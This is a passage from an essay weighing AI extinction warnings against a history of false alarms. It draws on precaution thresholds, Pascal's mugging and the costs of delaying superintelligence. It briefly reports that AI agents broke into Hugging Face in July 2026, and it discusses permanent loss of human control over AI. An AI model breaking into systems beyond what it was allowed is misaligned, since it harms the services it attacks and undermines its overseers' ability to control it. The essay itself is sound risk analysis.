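| 1,000 | 100,000 | Half | 2% |
| 1 | 100,000 | A thousandth | 1% |
| 1 | 100,000 | A millionth | Never |

A record of panics may therefore justify dismissing the first danger but not the second. The person in the earlier example, who lowered her estimate from 10 percent to 2 after counting forty panics in full, is exactly at the threshold for the smaller loss, so one more panic would persuade her to skip that precaution. She would need to hear of almost 50,000 panics before skipping the precaution against the larger loss.

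That comparison is unfair to the sceptic, because she shouldn't start at one in ten for both claims. Suppose she starts at 1 in 10,000 for the larger claim and holds that view just as firmly. Forty panics at full weight then lower her estimate to 0.002 percent, which equals the new threshold. The two effects cancel because her starting probability and her threshold have both fallen a thousandfold. But if she counts each panic, such as the scare about comics, as only a quarter of a case when judging extinction risk, her estimate is 0.005 percent, which is above the threshold, and she should take the precaution.

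A larger claimed harm makes a stronger case for precaution only when its probability falls more slowly than the loss grows. In Steinhardt's list of wars, famines and epidemics, events twice as deadly were about half as common, so expected deaths were the same at every scale. On the superforecasters' figures for AI, extinction is less than six times rarer than a smaller catastrophe but would kill up to ten times as many people, so it should worry them somewhat more than its low probability alone suggests.

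A bad record of warnings does not always stop sensible people from responding. About 70 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but 80 percent of the firms that Howard and colleagues surveyed around Dallas would take active steps in response to one. These firms may be too cautious. A warning covers about 275 square miles, while a tornado damages about one, so a particular firm's chance of being hit is around 0.1 percent. Responding costs an average American firm about $13,000, which is worth spending only if it would prevent roughly $12 million of loss when the firm is hit, or if it saves lives. When firms were instead told there was a 25 percent chance of a tornado nearby, only 19 percent would act. Howard and colleagues estimate that adding probabilities to warnings would save American firms between $2.3 billion and $7.6 billion a year.

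### Acting on a claim and believing it

The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the stakes affect what scientists should accept as well as what people should do. He reasoned that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". For example, we should require stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they exploded the first bomb, and whether they had thought about the question in those terms. If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, then at least he had thought about it that way.

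Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis once and for all cannot serve everyone who might use it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. The test might give enough confidence to inoculate a pet monkey but too little to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will be wrong for either the vet or the doctor. Jeffrey argued that she should instead tell both the probability that it is safe and let each decide.

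Jeffrey's division of labour suits the argument about AI better than Rudner's account does. A government considering safety inspections, an investor and a student choosing a career all need a probability based on the evidence. They can then act differently without disagreeing about the facts. On Rudner's account, all three would have to say whether they accept the extinction warning, and their answers might depend on the decisions they face. Jeffrey admitted that his view had a serious difficulty, since it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities. For AI, there is no agreed way to reach the probability of extinction.

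Keeping the probability of a harm separate from the decision to act on it avoids two common mistakes. One is to say that the stakes are too high for doubt, which treats the size of the loss as evidence that it will happen. The other is to list panics over novels and railways and conclude that governments should do nothing. Those panics are a reason to lower the probability, but the decision also depends on the size of the loss and the drawbacks of acting.

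Jeffrey found the same pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates admits he may be wrong that inquiry leads to knowledge but recommends inquiry anyway. If knowledge is worth 1,000 units and the effort takes 1, inquiry makes sense even when the chance of success is about one in a thousand. Jeffrey described this sort of faith as a commitment to a course of action, which is different from believing that a thesis is true. A minister could likewise support inspections of AI laboratories while thinking that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone.

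### No second try

People made many past technologies safe by using them, finding out what went wrong and correcting it. The Comet was the first jet airliner, and two of them broke up in flight within three months in 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split from fatigue, and designers learned from this how to build stronger aircraft. This complicates LeCun's comparison between AI safety and the safety of jets. Engineers did solve the problem once they had a design, but they learned part of the solution by studying crashes, which no one could do after an extinction.

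Extinction would leave nobody to investigate it, which is one reason to count the loss as larger than the number of deaths suggests. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was far greater than the difference between the first two, because survivors could rebuild a civilization that might last for a very long time. He expected most people to disagree.

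Whether people can recover from a harm also affects how far the record of past panics applies to it. Some of the old alarms look exaggerated because people corrected the harm. New Yorkers could bury the electric wires that had killed linemen, and wealthy countries cleaned their air. The record is good evidence that societies recover from mistakes they survive, but much weaker evidence about a mistake that nobody survives, even if the same habit of alarm produced both warnings. The same limit applies to a permanent loss of control, because people would be alive but, by definition, unable to correct what had happened.

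One reply is that AI may also fail in small, visible steps first, because companies may deploy a long series of improvements one at a time rather than launch a superintelligence all at once. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without killing anyone, and companies have since changed how they test such systems. If later failures grow gradually, people will have many chances to respond. If an AI accident killed 800 people and each later accident were ten times as deadly as the last, six more would happen before one that killed 8 billion. If each were a thousand times as deadly as the last, only two more would happen first.

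The reply is a good reason to expect warnings, but people still have to act on them, and the systems get harder to correct as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on them. A government can put off expensive measures until it sees small failures if those are certain to come first, but it could lose its only chance to act by waiting if the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from.

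### Pascal's mugging

Under the precaution rule, the threshold for acting falls as the claimed loss grows, so a claimant seems able to win any argument by naming a loss large enough that even a sceptic ought to act. Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and it has been known by that name since.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers and promises to repay him. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is about 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet. Baumann (2009) described this as a game in which one player names a probability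 of 1 in n, and the second player always wins by then naming a payoff larger than n.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the scene with extinction at stake. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague will kill everyone unless he buys the stranger a pint, because the brewery also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the story is true. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future if humanity survives, so buying the pint seems to save ten lives on average. The stranger then points out that every drive to the shops also has some minute chance of affecting humanity's survival, so a person who reasons this way would have to choose shops by their effect on that chance rather than by their prices.

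In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, accused people who warn about AI of Pascal's mugging. He called their claims speculation and said that equally plausible stories point the other way, since AI might bring about a utopia we should hurry to reach.

Part of the answer is the conjunction rule, which Pascal partly works out in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging". He gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of returning with 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. A listener should lower the probability as the promise grows, but the rule guarantees only that the probability can't rise. If it falls too slowly, the mugger's argument still succeeds.

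Most people who fear AI do not rely on tiny probabilities. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working on AI safety gave answers such as 10, 20 and 50 percent when asked how likely extinction was within ten years. The post's own estimate is about 1 percent, roughly the share of Americans who are in prison at any time. People reason about chances like that every day. If a library gives out free ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which day, dropping in to check is not a Pascalian gamble.

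Society also acts on much smaller probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggests one in a million as a conservative line, above which the accusation of Pascal's mugging doesn't apply. The 0.002 percent threshold in the example above is twenty times that. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from such failures are rarer still, but passengers are glad that pilots practise for them. Dismissing small risks one at a time can also be a serious mistake, because they add up. By the blogger's rough figures, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of injury, but doing it every day for eighty years carries about a 20 percent chance.

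A probability can still be suspect if someone made it up. One reader of that post proposed that even a one-in-a-trillion chance is respectable if astronomers calculated it from observations, and that a gamble becomes Pascalian when its probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. By this test, the accusation against AI warnings has some merit, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has good grounds for the published figures. The blogger agreed that readers should discount weakly supported figures, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but thought they should then act on the reduced figure. A 10 percent estimate would have to be 5,000 times too high for the true probability to be 0.002 percent.

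The mugging charge can also apply to a probable danger if the proposed action would remove too little of the risk. Nuclear war is a real danger, but nobody should pay a stranger who promises to prevent it with a spell. In the last row of the table, a precaution that removes a millionth of the risk is never worthwhile at that cost, however probable the danger. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* distinguishes whether one person should spend a career on AI safety, which depends on how much difference that person would make, from whether a country should regulate AI, which depends on what a whole government can do. For regulation, a high risk is usually a sufficient reply to the charge if strong action would work. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, noted that people in the field think even individuals have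 a low but real chance of affecting the outcome, as a voter or a malaria researcher does.

The accusation that an argument is a Pascal's wager fits best when the argument depends on septillions of people who may live in the far future. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* pointed out that a high chance of extinction weakens such arguments, because it makes that future less likely to exist. But a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive now is serious even without counting future people.

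### What a wrong precaution costs

The precaution in the example sacrificed 1 unit, but some proposals would sacrifice far more. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories disclose more and spreading power across more companies and countries. If the danger is not real, everyone would miss any benefits the technology would have brought during the delay.

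Unnecessary precautions have done harm. Fear of overpopulation helped justify coerced sterilization in India. When Germany closed nuclear power stations after 2011, coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Stephen Jarvis and two other economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the case against long delay in its starkest form. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that the average person now has 40 more years to live and would have about 1,400 if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if:

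(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any chance of extinction below 97 percent. When he assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer if the danger is high and people care less about the distant future.

The 97 percent figure depends on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom's claimed benefit is as large and untested as the claimed harm, so a sceptic should treat both the same way. Suppose a superintelligence that didn't kill us had only a 1 percent chance of delivering medicine that extended life that far, and life expectancy otherwise stayed the same. Average life expectancy after a safe launch would then be about 54 years, and launching would raise life expectancy overall only if the chance of extinction were below about 25 percent.

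Bostrom also counts only people who are alive today. In a note on the version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the aim of minimising existential risk as well, but left it out to keep the paper short. In the discussion under that post, he accepts that people who want happy lives for their children have a reason to wait longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for racing ahead and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

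At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay in building superintelligence. If a superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a delay that halved the chance of extinction would save more of the people alive today only if that chance were above about 15 percent. The threshold would be lower for anyone who counts future generations, or who thinks losing forty years of life is worse than losing four. But 15 percent is thousands of times higher than 0.002 percent, and with a threshold that high, a history of exaggerated alarms could reasonably change the decision.

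Delay might increase the total danger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases. Postponing it therefore lowers the total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with those threats. Computer hardware would also keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance abruptly when work resumed. McAleese favours measures that help in either case, including work on AI safety and on reducing other risks.

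### The reward for exaggeration

Because a larger possible loss lowers the evidence needed to justify action, campaigners have a reason to call a danger an extinction risk when they expect something smaller. If many of them do, the false-alarm rate for extinction warnings will rise, and each new warning will deserve less weight. Past critics of consumer technology, such as Wertham, don't seem to have exaggerated in this way, but campaigners who know that predictions of extinction get attention are more tempted to. Developers are similarly tempted to exaggerate benefits, since a promise to cure every disease makes any regulation look deadly.

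Exaggerating an already enormous harm adds little to the case for most cheap precautions, because the smaller harm would justify them too. If killing everyone is a loss of 100,000 units and killing a tenth of humanity is a loss of 10,000, the precaution is still worth taking when the smaller disaster is more than 0.02 percent likely. Someone who gives either disaster a 1 percent chance would therefore take the precaution. The larger claim matters when the probabilities are tiny or the precaution is very expensive.

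Lazar and colleagues, who denied that extinction should be a global priority, still wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle and build institutions to deal with present harms and prepare for new ones. The chance of more break-ins like July's might be enough to justify outside inspection of AI laboratories, without any claim about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a worldwide ban on advanced AI depends almost entirely on the extinction claim. How readily people make extinction claims about harmless technologies therefore matters far more for the ban than for inspections.
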